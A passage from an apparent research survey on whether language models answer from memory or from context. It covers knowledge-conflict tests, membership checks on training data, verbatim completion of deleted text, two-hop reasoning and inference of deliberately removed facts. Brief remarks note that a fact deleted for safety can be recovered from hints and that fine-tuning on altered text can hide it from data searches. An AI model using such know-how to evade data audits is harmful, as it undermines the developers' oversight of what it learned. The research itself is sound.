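With the standard question, Qwen3-14B favoured the real capital in 0.0% of prompts. When it was given "The capital of Poland is" to complete instead, the figure was 71.0%, and with "Of course" in front, 95.0%. That 95-point difference is the largest swing the paper reports. The 80 points in its abstract seem to come from an earlier test on Pythia alone. Qwen3-32B went from 2.1% to 95.2%, while no GPT-2 model moved by more than 16.4 points. Each model's training data and stored facts stayed the same throughout,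 so replacing the question with a sentence to complete was enough to move most of Qwen3-14B's answers from the context to memory. The closed-book check should therefore use the same wording as the conflict test, which the paper's check did not always do.

Other small changes had large effects. When the prompt stated the false capital twice instead of once, every Pythia model answered from the context between 85% and 97% of the time. For Pythia-2.8B, the rate rose from 29% to 93% when the text about plant cells came between the false statement and the question, but was 40.7% when that text came before the false statement.

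### When the model's own answer was right

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) included the closed-book check in *ClashEval*. They asked each of six models 1,294 questions on drug doses, sports records, news and other subjects, first with no supporting text and then with a document that gave either the correct answer or an altered one. Altered numbers ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it. Altered names and places ranged from plausible alternatives to absurd ones, such as "Miameme" for Miami.

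When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document was wrong, it gave the document's answer 60.8% of the time and its own 32.7%. Claude Opus gave the document's answer in 31.3% of such cases. These are 2024 models, and the researchers deliberately included many more errors than ordinary documents contain. But the result doesn't depend on missing knowledge, because the model had just answered each of these questions correctly.

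Memory still had some influence. Models followed the document less often when they gave their own answer a higher probability, but only slightly. A rise of 10 percentage points in that probability lowered the rate of following the document by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Models also followed the document less often when its value was implausible. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine. It accepted a document that gave 45 mg but returned to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. The reference value was 30 mg, so a model can fall back on its own answer even when that answer is wrong.

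Jeripity Venkata found that more recent models follow the context at least as readily. He asked five models 450 questions on topics such as film directors, putting a false sentence before each question. GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 98.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 99.1% of the time. In a harder version, the prompt began with a reminder of the model's earlier answer. The middle column below covers only questions the model had answered correctly closed-book. The last column comes from a separate test of 100 questions, in which he told the model to use its own knowledge and not the document.

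| Model | Gave the false answer after a reminder of its own correct one | Gave the false answer when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.2% | 11.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.2% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 77.5% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 56.6% | 50.6% |

For most of these models, it made little difference how well known the fact was when they were given only the false sentence. It mattered more when the conversation also included the model's own earlier answer. In that setting, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer for 94.6% of the questions about the least viewed Wikipedia subjects and 71.0% of those about the most viewed. (The paper's discussion section wrongly attributes the higher figure to well-known facts.) Gemini's rate hardly varied with page views. Jeripity Venkata didn't control for whether the first answer was right,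 so this difference, like the one for capitals, may partly reflect how many of the facts in each group the model had learned.

### Unchanging facts are easier to override

Augenstein reports that contradictory context shifted models' answers more for facts that never change than for facts that change over time. The result comes from DynamicQA, a dataset that she and her colleagues built, which also contains facts that people dispute. The researchers gave models a context that contradicted each fact and measured how far the distribution of answers shifted. One might have expected unchanging facts to be the hardest to override, because the training data state them consistently.

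Given this result, a false sentence in the context should shift a model's answer about Poland's capital more than its answer about Poland's prime minister. That is awkward for systems that look facts up, since a model needs to update facts like who is prime minister. How changeable a fact is also predicted the shift better than its popularity did, so the number of times a model saw a fact isn't the best available guide to whether it will keep its answer when the context contradicts it.

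Jeripity Venkata looked for the same effect and didn't find it once he accounted for popularity. He measured changeability by the number of edits to a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The two results are compatible because most of his questions were about finished works such as films, whose directors don't change, and because he counted edits to the whole entry instead of the fact in question.

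Augenstein also cautions against applying these rates to ordinary use. In a dataset of real claims and the documents found for them, her group saw far fewer conflicts than in artificial datasets, and models rejected the context less often.

### How a strong memory can lose

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, describe how a model combines its own answer with one that somebody supplies. Let $q$ be the probabilities the model gives to possible answers before it sees the evidence, and $p$ the probabilities afterwards. For the supplied answer $v$ and a rival $y$,

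$$\log\frac{p(v)}{p(y)} = w\,\log\frac{q(v)}{q(y)} + \phi.$$

The term $\phi$ is how much the evidence favors $v$, and $w$ is the weight on the model's prior, its original preference between the two answers. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, $w$ is 1, because new evidence adds to the prior log-odds without shrinking them. Kawada and Kellis estimated $w$ for nine models on arithmetic problems and found values between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave their priors less weight than Bayes' rule does.

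For example, suppose that without any context a model favours Warsaw over London by 900 to 1, so the prior log-odds for London are $-\log 900$, or about −6.8 in natural-log units. The prompt then states that London is the capital, which adds $\phi = 4$, an invented value, to the log-odds. If the prior has full weight, the result is −6.8 + 4 = −2.8, and Warsaw is still much more likely. Discounting the prior with $w = 0.4$ shrinks it to about −2.7, so the result is +1.3 and London becomes more likely.

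| Odds of Warsaw over London with no context | Chance of London, $w = 1$ | Chance of London, $w = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 900 to 1 | 5.7% | 78% |
| 9,000 to 1 | 0.6% | 59% |
| 90,000 to 1 | 0.06% | 36% |

Each further row could represent a model that has seen the fact more often. When $w$ is 0.4, making the prior ten times stronger multiplies the final odds in Warsaw's favour by only $10^{0.4}$, or about 2.5. Repetition in training still raises those odds, but much less than it would if the model gave its prior full weight.

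Repetition in the prompt is far more effective on this account. A second message acts on the probabilities left by the first, so the original prior gets a weight of $w^2$, here 0.16. In the bottom row, a second statement with the same push would raise London's chance from 36% to about 98%. Fouilhé and colleagues saw a similar jump when they stated the false capital twice, though Kawada and Kellis were describing separate messages rather than a repeated sentence.

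Kawada and Kellis tested reasoning problems in areas such as arithmetic, logic and genetics, not the recall of capitals, and $w$ varied with the model and the subject. The numbers in the table therefore only illustrate the mechanism. The general pattern still fits ClashEval, where a model's use of the document declined only gradually as its confidence in its own answer increased.

A strong memory that loses hasn't necessarily lost wrongly. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, work out what a system ought to do when its memory and its context disagree. If $E$ is the evidence available in a particular case,

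$$\log\frac{P(\text{context right}\mid E)}{P(\text{memory right}\mid E)} = \log\frac{\rho_c}{\rho_m} + \log\frac{P(E\mid \text{context right})}{P(E\mid \text{memory right})},$$

where $\rho_c$ and $\rho_m$ are how often the context and the memory turn out to be right in such disagreements. The first term here describes the two sources in general, not the model's preference between Warsaw and London. In a company's well-kept product manual, the context might be right in 80% of conflicts and the memory in 10%, which favours the context by 8 to 1. On web pages that somebody has filled with false claims, those figures could be reversed. A model can't tell from the size of the disagreement which of these settings it is in, and Pham and Tran show that no rule fixed in advance does well in both.

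### Obedience or weak memory

One objection to all these tests is that they measure obedience. A prompt that states something and then asks about it may amount to a request to answer from the statement. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their question is ambiguous in this way, and the standard prompt in ClashEval told models to use the retrieved text. A model could therefore answer "London" because it was following the prompt, even if its memory of Warsaw was strong.

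There is good evidence that several models still have a fact in memory when they answer from the context instead. When Jeripity Venkata told five models to answer only from a document containing a false sentence, all of them gave the false answer essentially every time. When he told them to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer in only 6.1% of cases, even though the same sentence was still in its context.

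Obedience doesn't fully explain why models answer from the context. Fouilhé and colleagues changed the false statement to a denial, as in "The capital of Poland is not London." Pythia-12B's preference for the named city fell from 51% to 9%, but Pythia-160M still preferred it 97% of the time, copying a city that the prompt had ruled out. DeepSeek V3 gave the document's answer in 70.8% of cases even when told not to use it. Kawada and Kellis found that some models correctly rejected a proposed solution to a logic problem when asked to judge it, but then adopted the same solution in 93% to 100% of cases when asked to solve the problem.

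Pham and Tran allowed models to use what they knew, but supplied wrong facts for questions the models had answered correctly closed-book. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gave the right answer only 8.2% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B 12.0%. Llama's low score came mainly from declining to answer rather than following the context. It gave a wrong answer in about a fifth of cases and declined in most of the rest. In a larger system that had the models write down what they knew before answering, the share of right answers rose to 67.0% for Qwen and 32.2% for Llama.

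If the answer changes whenever the city in the prompt changes, it relied on the context rather than the training data. This is true whether the model has firmly stored Warsaw and is following an instruction or never stored Warsaw at all, and however many times the corpus states the fact.

The reason does help predict the next answer. If the user deletes the false sentence or tells the model to ignore it, the first model can answer "Warsaw" from memory, but the second can't. The closed-book question distinguishes the two models, but it can't show which source either used when the false sentence was there.

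## Facts never stated in training but answered from the parameters

A language model can take an answer from the prompt even when its training data stated the fact many times. It can also answer from its parameters, with no supporting text in the prompt, about something its training data never stated. In that case, it may be combining related facts, following a general pattern or guessing. What such an answer shows depends on exactly what the training data lacked.

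### What "unseen" can mean

An auditor who reports that a model never saw that Warsaw is Poland's capital could mean any of four things.

| What the training data lacks | How to check | Where the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| A document, such as the encyclopedia article on Poland | Look for its address or its text in the corpus | Other sites may carry copies, and other documents may state the same fact |
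| A string, such as "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" | Search for the exact words, or for shorter runs of them | The search misses paraphrases, translations and some near-duplicates |
| The fact in any wording | Search for documents that name both Poland and Warsaw, and read them | Some documents use a name or a language that the search left out |
| Anything that implies the fact | No search can settle this, so researchers invent facts at random | A model can still guess correctly |

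An auditor learns least from a document's absence from the training data, because other documents can make up for it. Training on some papers, for example, made OLMo 2 better at predicting others it had never trained on.

Searching for an exact string misses documents that state the same fact in other words. Even a search for documents that contain both "Poland" and "Warsaw" would miss a document that contained only "Warsaw, the Polish capital, lies on the Vistula" or "Stolicą Polski jest Warszawa".

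A corpus that never states that Warsaw is Poland's capital may still imply it, for example by reporting that Poland's parliament and president both sit there. Nobody can search a large corpus for every set of sentences that together imply a fact. Researchers who need certainty therefore invent facts at random, as Allen-Zhu and Li did for their biographies, so that nothing else in the data provides evidence about them.

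### Deleted text that a model still completes

Most checks of training data look for strings, because a computer can do this quickly. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, show how much such checks can miss. They start from a common definition, under which a text $x$ is a member of a corpus $D$ if it shares a run of $n$ consecutive tokens with any text in it:

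$$\exists\, y \in D : G_n(x) \cap G_n(y) \neq \varnothing,$$

where $G_n(x)$ is the set of all runs of $n$ tokens in $x$.

The result depends heavily on $n$. If each word counts as a token, a search with $n = 3$ matches "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" to "The capital of France is Paris", because both contain "The capital of". A search with $n = 5$ misses "Warsaw became the capital of Poland after Kraków", which shares only four consecutive words with the first sentence. To check whether test questions had leaked into the training data, the developers of Llama 3 looked for matching runs of 8 tokens, and the developers of GPT-4 looked for matching runs of 50 characters.

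Liu and colleagues trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded where it reproduced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 sequences. They then deleted those sequences, trained a new model on what remained and repeated the test.

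New models trained without exact copies of the sequences still completed up to 40% of them. Also deleting every passage that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences reduced the figure to about 1%.

The completions that survived had ordinary explanations. The researchers searched the original corpus for text similar to a random selection of them and found near-duplicates every time. With the weaker filter, the surviving sequences included famous quotations. With the stronger one, they were mostly patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment on OLMo 2 1B, reports that many of the passages this model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate. People copy such text with small changes, which may be why near-duplicates are so common.

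A completed passage that isn't in the corpus is therefore weak evidence that a model has produced something new. In most of these cases, the corpus contained the content but not the exact string. Someone could also deliberately fine-tune a model on altered versions of a text so that it learns the text but no search of the training data finds it.

### Regularities and guesses

A model can also be right about a fact it never saw because the question hints at the answer. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has learned where she was born or because her name looks Swedish, and counting correct answers can't distinguish the two.

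Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, developed PrISM, a method that sorts a model's answers by three criteria to separate fact recall from heuristics and guesswork.

| Scenario | Does the answer complete a fact? | Is the model confident? | Is it free of heuristics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | No | | |
| Guesswork | Yes | No | |
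| Heuristics recall | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exact fact recall | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An answer completes a fact if the prompt gives a subject and a relation and the answer is of the right type, such as a place when the prompt asks where someone was born. The model counts as confident if the answer is among its top three for at least five paraphrases of the prompt. To detect heuristics, the researchers looked for words shared by the subject and the answer, personal names that suggest the answer, and prompts that favour one answer regardless of the subject. For example, a model might complete "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" only because "London" often follows "was born in". For exact recall, the researchers also required that the answer be correct and that the subject be popular enough on Wikipedia that the model had probably memorised the fact.

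To collect examples of heuristics recall, researchers generated names of people who don't exist. Unless a name happened to match a real person's, the training data couldn't have stated anything about these people or implied where they were born. The models still gave confident answers. GPT-2 XL produced 8,352 examples, and two Llama 2 models produced similar numbers. The answers came from the models' parameters, even though the facts were unseen in every sense in the table above and no correct answers existed.

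Saynova and colleagues also re-examined 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly. Earlier researchers had used these prompts to study how models recall facts. Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on heuristics, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised. The two groups may overlap, but each is a substantial share of the answers that earlier researchers had treated as recall.

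The model's internal processing also differed between the scenarios. In causal tracing, researchers corrupt the model's representation of the subject, then restore the original values at one token and layer at a time and measure how much of the answer's probability returns. For exact recall, the most important values were in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, in the part of each layer that processes every token separately. For guesswork and generic text, late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most. No single position stood out for heuristics recall.

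In GPT-2 XL, blocking information flow from the subject's name to the end of the prompt lowered the answer's probability by about 80% in exact recall, 40% in guesswork and 7% in generic text. It made little difference in heuristics recall. When the researchers mixed equal shares of recall, heuristics and guesswork, the average pattern looked like recall alone. Averaging over all of a model's correct answers could therefore hide the guesses among them.

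A small classifier that used the causal-tracing results identified the scenario 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, against 25% by chance. But the heuristics examples all concerned invented people and the recall examples concerned well-known subjects, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise unfamiliar names. Saynova and colleagues also note that their filters can only show that a heuristic was possible, and that some doubtful examples got past them.

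### Combining two known facts

A model may also work out an unstated fact from two stated ones, as in the example of Carlos, the party and Susan's home in Philadelphia. Researchers test this with two-hop questions, such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model has to connect Johansson to 1984 and 1984 to the United States. The linking item, here 1984, is called the bridge.

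A correct answer to that question proves little, because Johansson is American and her name often appears near "United States". Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to remove such cases. They searched six public training corpora, totaling about 4.8 billion documents, and kept a question only if no document contained both its subject and its answer, under any listed name for either. They also dropped universities and people whose names suggested the country, since a model can guess the country from a name like "University of Washington".

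The researchers ran further checks on each model separately. They asked each question again without the subject's name and excluded it if the model still answered correctly. They also excluded cases in which the model wrote down the bridge before answering. They then measured the share of two-hop questions each model answered correctly, counting only those for which it knew both single facts. The table gives this share for the two best of the 41 models.

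| Type of bridge | Questions in the dataset | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| University | 58 | Too few to compare | Too few to compare |
| City | 33 | Too few to compare | Too few to compare |

Both models usually answered correctly when the bridge was a country, as in a question asking for the national anthem of the country where a particular university is based, but they nearly always failed when it was a year. Their overall scores of 8.4% and 7.6% mainly reflect the large number of questions about years, and the same models would have scored much higher on a dataset with more questions about countries.

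The high scores for countries come from at most 166 questions, and the search covered public corpora rather than the models' actual training data. Checking with Google Search as well lowered the scores by only about 3% of their value, so documents outside those corpora probably don't explain the high scores. But shortcuts matter a great deal on a similar dataset without these precautions, where the models scored about three times as high overall.

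Yang and colleagues could rule out shortcuts more firmly for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model because they had every sequence it trained on. For 110 questions, the model learned both single facts, never saw the subject and the answer in the same sequence, and didn't seem to be guessing. It answered 13 of these correctly at some point during training, 12 of them only after it had learned both facts. The researchers tested 557 saved copies of the model and counted a question as answered if any copy got it right, so a few of the 13 may have been luck. But answering only after learning both facts is what one would expect if the model was combining them.

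### When knowing both facts isn't enough

Models often fail two-hop questions even when they have learned both facts. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, looked for the cause in the training data. They extended Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies by giving each of 100,000 invented people a friend and an enemy. For example, a model might learn that Zinedine's closest friend is Thierry, and when Thierry was born. The model is then asked when Zinedine's closest friend was born, in a question that doesn't name Thierry.

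The researchers divided the people into two groups that had no friends or enemies in common. The training data included varied biographies of everyone, but only one group, the exposed group, also appeared in text that combined two facts. Some of this text named the bridge and some left it out. It included both ordinary prose and short structured statements in the format databases use for linked facts. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of the exposed group and tested them on the remaining quarter and on the held-out group, for whom the data stated only single facts.

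| Model and additional text about the exposed group | Exposed: single facts | Exposed: two-hop | Held-out: single facts | Held-out: two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, single facts only | 97% | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| GPT-2, two-hop prose that names the bridge | 96% | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| GPT-2, two-hop statements without the bridge | 96% | 71% | 40% | 1% |
| GPT-2, all the two-hop formats | 99% | 76% | 82% | 1% |
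| Llama-style model, two-hop statements without the bridge | 98% | 77% | 99% | 1% |

The top row gives the paper's main result, that models with 97% accuracy on single facts almost never combined them. But nobody in that condition appeared in two-hop text, so the row can't show the effect of exposure to such text. The third row has a different weakness, because models recalled only 40% of single facts about the held-out group and so often lacked the facts to combine.

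The clearest comparison is in the bottom row, where the Llama-style model recalled single facts about both groups almost perfectly but answered 77% of two-hop questions about exposed people and 1% about the others. Exposure didn't teach a general method even for the exposed group, because accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1% or 2%. Karmim and colleagues conclude that models learned associations about particular people and that exposure to combined facts is necessary for this kind of reasoning.

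Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested questions whose bridge, the entity linking the two facts, appeared in no two-hop training example. A standard transformer answered almost none of them. Two variants of a modified design, which passes the text through its layers a second time and supplies the bridge as if it were an input word, answered almost all of them, but only when trained to predict the answer alone. When the variants were trained on every token, as language models normally are, their accuracy rose and then declined. Whether a model can answer such questions therefore depends on its design and training objective as well as on the data.

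### What this means for large models

The models in Karmim and colleagues' experiments had at most 774 million parameters and trained only on artificial text. The researchers argue that size wouldn't change the outcome, because more parameters can't supply a missing training signal. Their evidence is that models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters all scored 1% on the held-out group. That range is too narrow to show whether the same is true of models hundreds of times larger.

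Some evidence suggests that size alone doesn't solve the problem. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026), a later paper in the same series as the biography experiments, reports that models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, couldn't reliably answer very simple two-hop questions about birth years. Transformers got about half right, compared with a third for guessing, and lost most of that advantage when the researchers added unrelated text. However, the facts were in the prompt, so this tests combining facts rather than recalling them.

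GPT-4o's success with countries doesn't contradict the exposure result. Yang and colleagues removed questions whose subject and answer appeared together in a document, but they didn't remove other text that combined facts about the same subject or country. Web pages often do this, for example by giving the currency or head of state of the country where a university is based. Yang and colleagues suggest that models may learn country facts in combination more often than facts about years, though they haven't tested this. Karmim and colleagues also leave open whether related facts that occur together in ordinary long documents could have the same effect as their special training text.

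These studies also concern answers given immediately, without written reasoning. When Yang and colleagues let GPT-4o write out its reasoning first, it answered 92.8% of the two-hop questions correctly, up from 7.6%. Once the model has written "1984", only a single-fact question remains. Many current models reason in writing by default, so they can get past this limit whenever they know both facts, and they are still answering from memory. WikiProfile's small category of "inference without encoding" may include some answers of this kind. Yang and colleagues tested models from 2024, and newer ones may also do better without written reasoning. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the gap as persistent but notes that failures vary between subjects and settings.

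### Inferring what the training data implies

The training data states each fact needed to answer a two-hop question, but a model can also infer a fact when no single training text states any part of it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and a place with a meaningless label, such as "City 50337". One training example gives the place's distance from Sydney as 16,900 km, which puts it somewhere on a large circle around Sydney. Distances from several other cities narrow the location down to Paris.

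The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden city and added noise to the distances, so the model couldn't simply match them to distances it had memorised. The data included 5,045 examples for each of five hidden cities. When asked which city a label stood for, the fine-tuned models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred to answer questions about typical food in the hidden city, giving the correct option an average probability of 57% even though the other options came from neighbouring countries.

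Another experiment trained models on coin flips. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, with 90% confidence, takes at least 122 flips, so a handful of examples couldn't reveal which coin was used. The models' direct answers weren't very accurate, but models trained on the 80% coin gave the answer "80%" a higher probability than models trained on the 70% coin. The researchers could use these probabilities to identify the correct coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models.

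In a third task, Treutlein and colleagues trained models on inputs and outputs of simple functions with random names. The models could often write down a function's definition, such as $x + 14$. To check that the models weren't just giving popular functions, the researchers compared how often a model gave a definition for the right name and for the other names. The models could also work out an input from an output, although the training examples only went from input to output. The researchers suggest that the reversal curse didn't apply because the models could already invert simple functions.

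The ability was unreliable. Models did poorly on more complex functions, and performance varied with the wording of the prompt. The training data was also unusually helpful, since it repeated the same label thousands of times and contained little else, while a web corpus scatters its hints among unrelated text. Treutlein and colleagues studied the problem because developers may try to keep a dangerous fact out of a model by deleting every statement of it. Their experiments show that a model can sometimes recover a deleted fact from the remaining hints, but they don't establish how often this happens in ordinary pretraining.

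### The same mechanism can produce errors

Inferences from training data can be wrong. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that models make good and bad inferences in the same way. Suppose the training data states that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. A model may reasonably infer that Raul speaks French. If the data instead states that Alice lives in Paris and programs in Java, the model may infer, without good reason, that Raul programs in Java.

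Researchers tested five open models on people with invented names. Each person had one of five facts, such as a city, and the property always paired with it, such as a language. The fine-tuning data included the fact for everyone but the property for only 20% of the people. For each remaining person, the researchers ranked all ten facts and properties by the probability the model gave them. A rank of 0 means the matching property had the highest probability. A model that placed the five properties above the five facts, but in random order, would average a rank of 2.

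| Model | City and its real language | City and a wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

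All five models learned the real pairing almost perfectly, probably because pretraining had already taught them that Parisians speak French. The arbitrary pairings also carried over to new people, but less evenly. The average was below 2 in 17 of the 20 cases, though some of those, such as Gemma's 1.64 for colours, were only slightly better than random ordering. Qwen showed no sign of having learned two of the pairings. As few as four examples of a pairing could be enough for a model to pick up a false regularity.

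Huang and colleagues explain this with a much simpler model that has only one layer. They show that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters, favours solutions in which a certain matrix has a small nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it tends to be small when the rows repeat a few patterns. As a simplified illustration, let the rows stand for Alice and Raul and the columns for "Paris" and "French". Training fixes three of the entries and leaves Raul's French open:

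$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & x \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $x = 0$, the nuclear norm is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24. With $x = 1$, the two rows are identical and the norm falls to 2, the lowest possible value. Keeping the norm small therefore sets $x = 1$, which means that Raul speaks French. The calculation is the same with "Java" in place of "French", because it ignores whether one property really follows from the other. The proof covers only the one-layer model, so it offers only a possible explanation for the five larger models.

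### What absence changes

Removing a fact from the training data usually makes a model much less likely to recall it. Kandpal and colleagues saw accuracy fall sharply when they deleted the documents supporting frequent facts, and the five-token filter eliminated about 99% of the completions in Liu and colleagues' experiment. How much an auditor can conclude from an absence depends on what is absent. If the corpus lacks only one string, the model may have learned the same content from a near-copy. If it lacks every statement of the fact, the model may still infer the fact from others. If nothing in the corpus even implies the fact, the model can still answer, but it can be right only by luck.

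A model that has never seen a fact also has less in its parameters that could conflict with a passage in the prompt. Its parameters may still favor South Korea as the birthplace of someone called Kye Ji-Su, for example, and that could compete with a passage that names another country. The experiments on heuristics, two-hop questions and inferred facts supplied no such passage, so they don't show how often a model would give the answer its parameters favor instead of the one in the passage.

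The correctness of an answer doesn't show whether the training data stated the fact. If a developer removes the only page that gives a village schoolteacher's maiden name from the training data, trains a model on the rest, and asks it for the name, the model may answer from its parameters with a surname that is common in the region. If 2% of local families have that surname, the guess has about a 2% chance of being right.

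## What membership can and cannot tell about the source of an answer

Anyone who finds a fact in a model's training data and concludes that the model answered from memory is relying on three premises:

1. The fact was in the training data.
2. The model stores the facts in its training data.
3. The model uses the facts it has stored.

The conclusion would follow if all three always held, but each sometimes fails. An auditor often can't establish that the model saw the item at all. Even with a twin model for comparison, the KTH group detected only 3.8% of the documents that OLMo 2 had seen once, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Models also fail to store many rare facts, or store them in a form that a question can't retrieve. BLOOM missed about three quarters of the questions that had around ten relevant training documents. Finally, models don't always use what they can recall. When GPT-4o had just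 answered a question correctly and was then given a document with a false answer, it gave the false answer 60.8% of the time.

The absence of a fact from the training data also doesn't show that a model took its answer from the prompt, because models answer from their parameters even about people who don't exist.

An answer is still more likely to have come from memory if the training data contained the fact than if it didn't. How useful this is depends on how often answers come from memory overall.

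### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a model answers 1,000 questions, each with a supporting passage in the prompt. Half of the questions concern facts it saw in training. It could answer 60% of these without the passage, and it relies on memory for half of that 60%, so memory supplies 30% of the answers about seen facts. For the questions about unseen facts, it could infer or guess 10% of the answers without the passage, and it again relies on memory for half of those, or 5%. Every other answer comes from the passage.

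| | From memory | From context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Not seen in training | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Total | 175 | 825 | 1,000 |

Memory-based answers are six times as common for seen facts as for unseen ones. That sounds like strong evidence, but seen facts also account for many of the context-based answers. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an answer about a seen fact came from memory:

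$$\frac{P(\text{memory}\mid\text{seen})}{P(\text{context}\mid\text{seen})} = \frac{P(\text{memory})}{P(\text{context})}\times\frac{P(\text{seen}\mid\text{memory})}{P(\text{seen}\mid\text{context})} = \frac{175}{825}\times\frac{0.857}{0.424} \approx 0.43.$$

Before we check the training data, the odds that the answer came from memory rather than context are 175 to 825, or 0.21. Finding the fact there only doubles these odds, because the ratio of six compares seen facts with unseen ones, not with the average question. Context is therefore still the more likely source. Not finding the fact divides the odds by four, so in this example absence is the more informative result.

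Suppose an auditor has a perfect membership classifier and treats "seen" as "answered from memory" and "not seen" as "answered from context". The auditor names the source correctly for 625 answers (150 from memory and 475 from context), or 62.5%. Someone who always said "context" without looking at the training data would be right 82.5% of the time.

Let $a$ be the share of memory-based answers among seen facts, $b$ the share among unseen facts, and $s$ the share of facts that the model saw. The auditor's rule is right with probability $sa + (1-s)(1-b)$, and always saying "context" is right with probability $s(1-a) + (1-s)(1-b)$. The difference is

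$$s(2a-1),$$

so the auditor's rule does better only if memory supplies more than half of the answers about seen facts. The rate for unseen facts drops out, which means that a ratio of sixty between the two rates wouldn't help either.

| Memory-based, seen facts | Memory-based, unseen facts | Share of facts seen | Auditor's rule is right | Always "context" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 50% | 62.5% | 82.5% |
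| 30% | 0.5% | 50% | 64.8% | 84.8% |
| 30% | 5% | 90% | 36.5% | 72.5% |
| 50% | 5% | 50% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| 70% | 5% | 50% | 82.5% | 62.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The bottom row describes closed-book questions. The model has no passage to draw on, so every answer comes from its parameters, and the auditor is wrong about every unseen fact.

Real models are on both sides of the 50% line. In the capitals test by Fouilhé and colleagues, Qwen3-14B was far below it and the assistant version of Ministral-3 14B was far above it. The auditor's rule would do very badly on the first model and well on the second, though both have surely seen the capitals many times.

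A membership label that is poor at naming the source can still help to rank answers. Take one memory-based and one context-based answer at random from the 1,000. The memory-based one is more likely to concern a seen fact, and a perfect membership label ranks such pairs with an AUC of 0.72. If a classifier's score reflects membership and nothing else about the source, then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{source}} = \tfrac12 + \big(\text{AUC}_{\text{membership}} - \tfrac12\big)(0.857 - 0.424).$$

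A classifier with an AUC of 0.95 for membership would therefore have an AUC of about 0.70 for the source of the answer. That would be of some use to an auditor deciding which answers to check first.

Asking each question without the passage would be more useful. In the example, the model can't answer 650 of the questions without it, which rules out memory for those answers. The other 350 answers are split evenly between memory and context. Knowing which of those 350 facts the model had seen in training wouldn't help separate them, because the example assumes that the model uses memory equally often for seen and unseen facts. In practice, a model might rely on memory more for a fact it has seen often than for one it has inferred, so membership could still help a little.

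### A probe trained on membership labels

A more ambitious approach looks inside the model as it answers. In May 2026, Yu, Xing and colleagues presented a method called Computational Reality Monitoring in *The Attribution Blind Spot: Detecting When Language Models Rely on Memory Rather Than Retrieved Context*. It uses a classifier, which can be called a membership-conditioned probe, to predict from a model's outputs or internal states whether a text was in its training data. They named the method after psychology research on how people tell what they perceived from what they imagined.

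The researchers ran each model twice on the same request, which was usually to continue a passage. The prompt contained the full 128-token passage in one run and left it out in the other. They then compared the two runs at three levels:

- **Outputs.** They measured how far apart the two generated texts were in meaning, using a separate model that turns text into vectors.
- **Probabilities.** At each step, they measured how much the passage changed the model's probabilities for the next token.
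- **Internal states.** At each of several layers, they took the model's activations at the last token of the prompt and subtracted one run from the other.

The internal difference has thousands of dimensions, so they reduced it to one number per layer,

$$f_\ell = \langle h^{c}_\ell - h^{0}_\ell,\; v_\ell\rangle,$$

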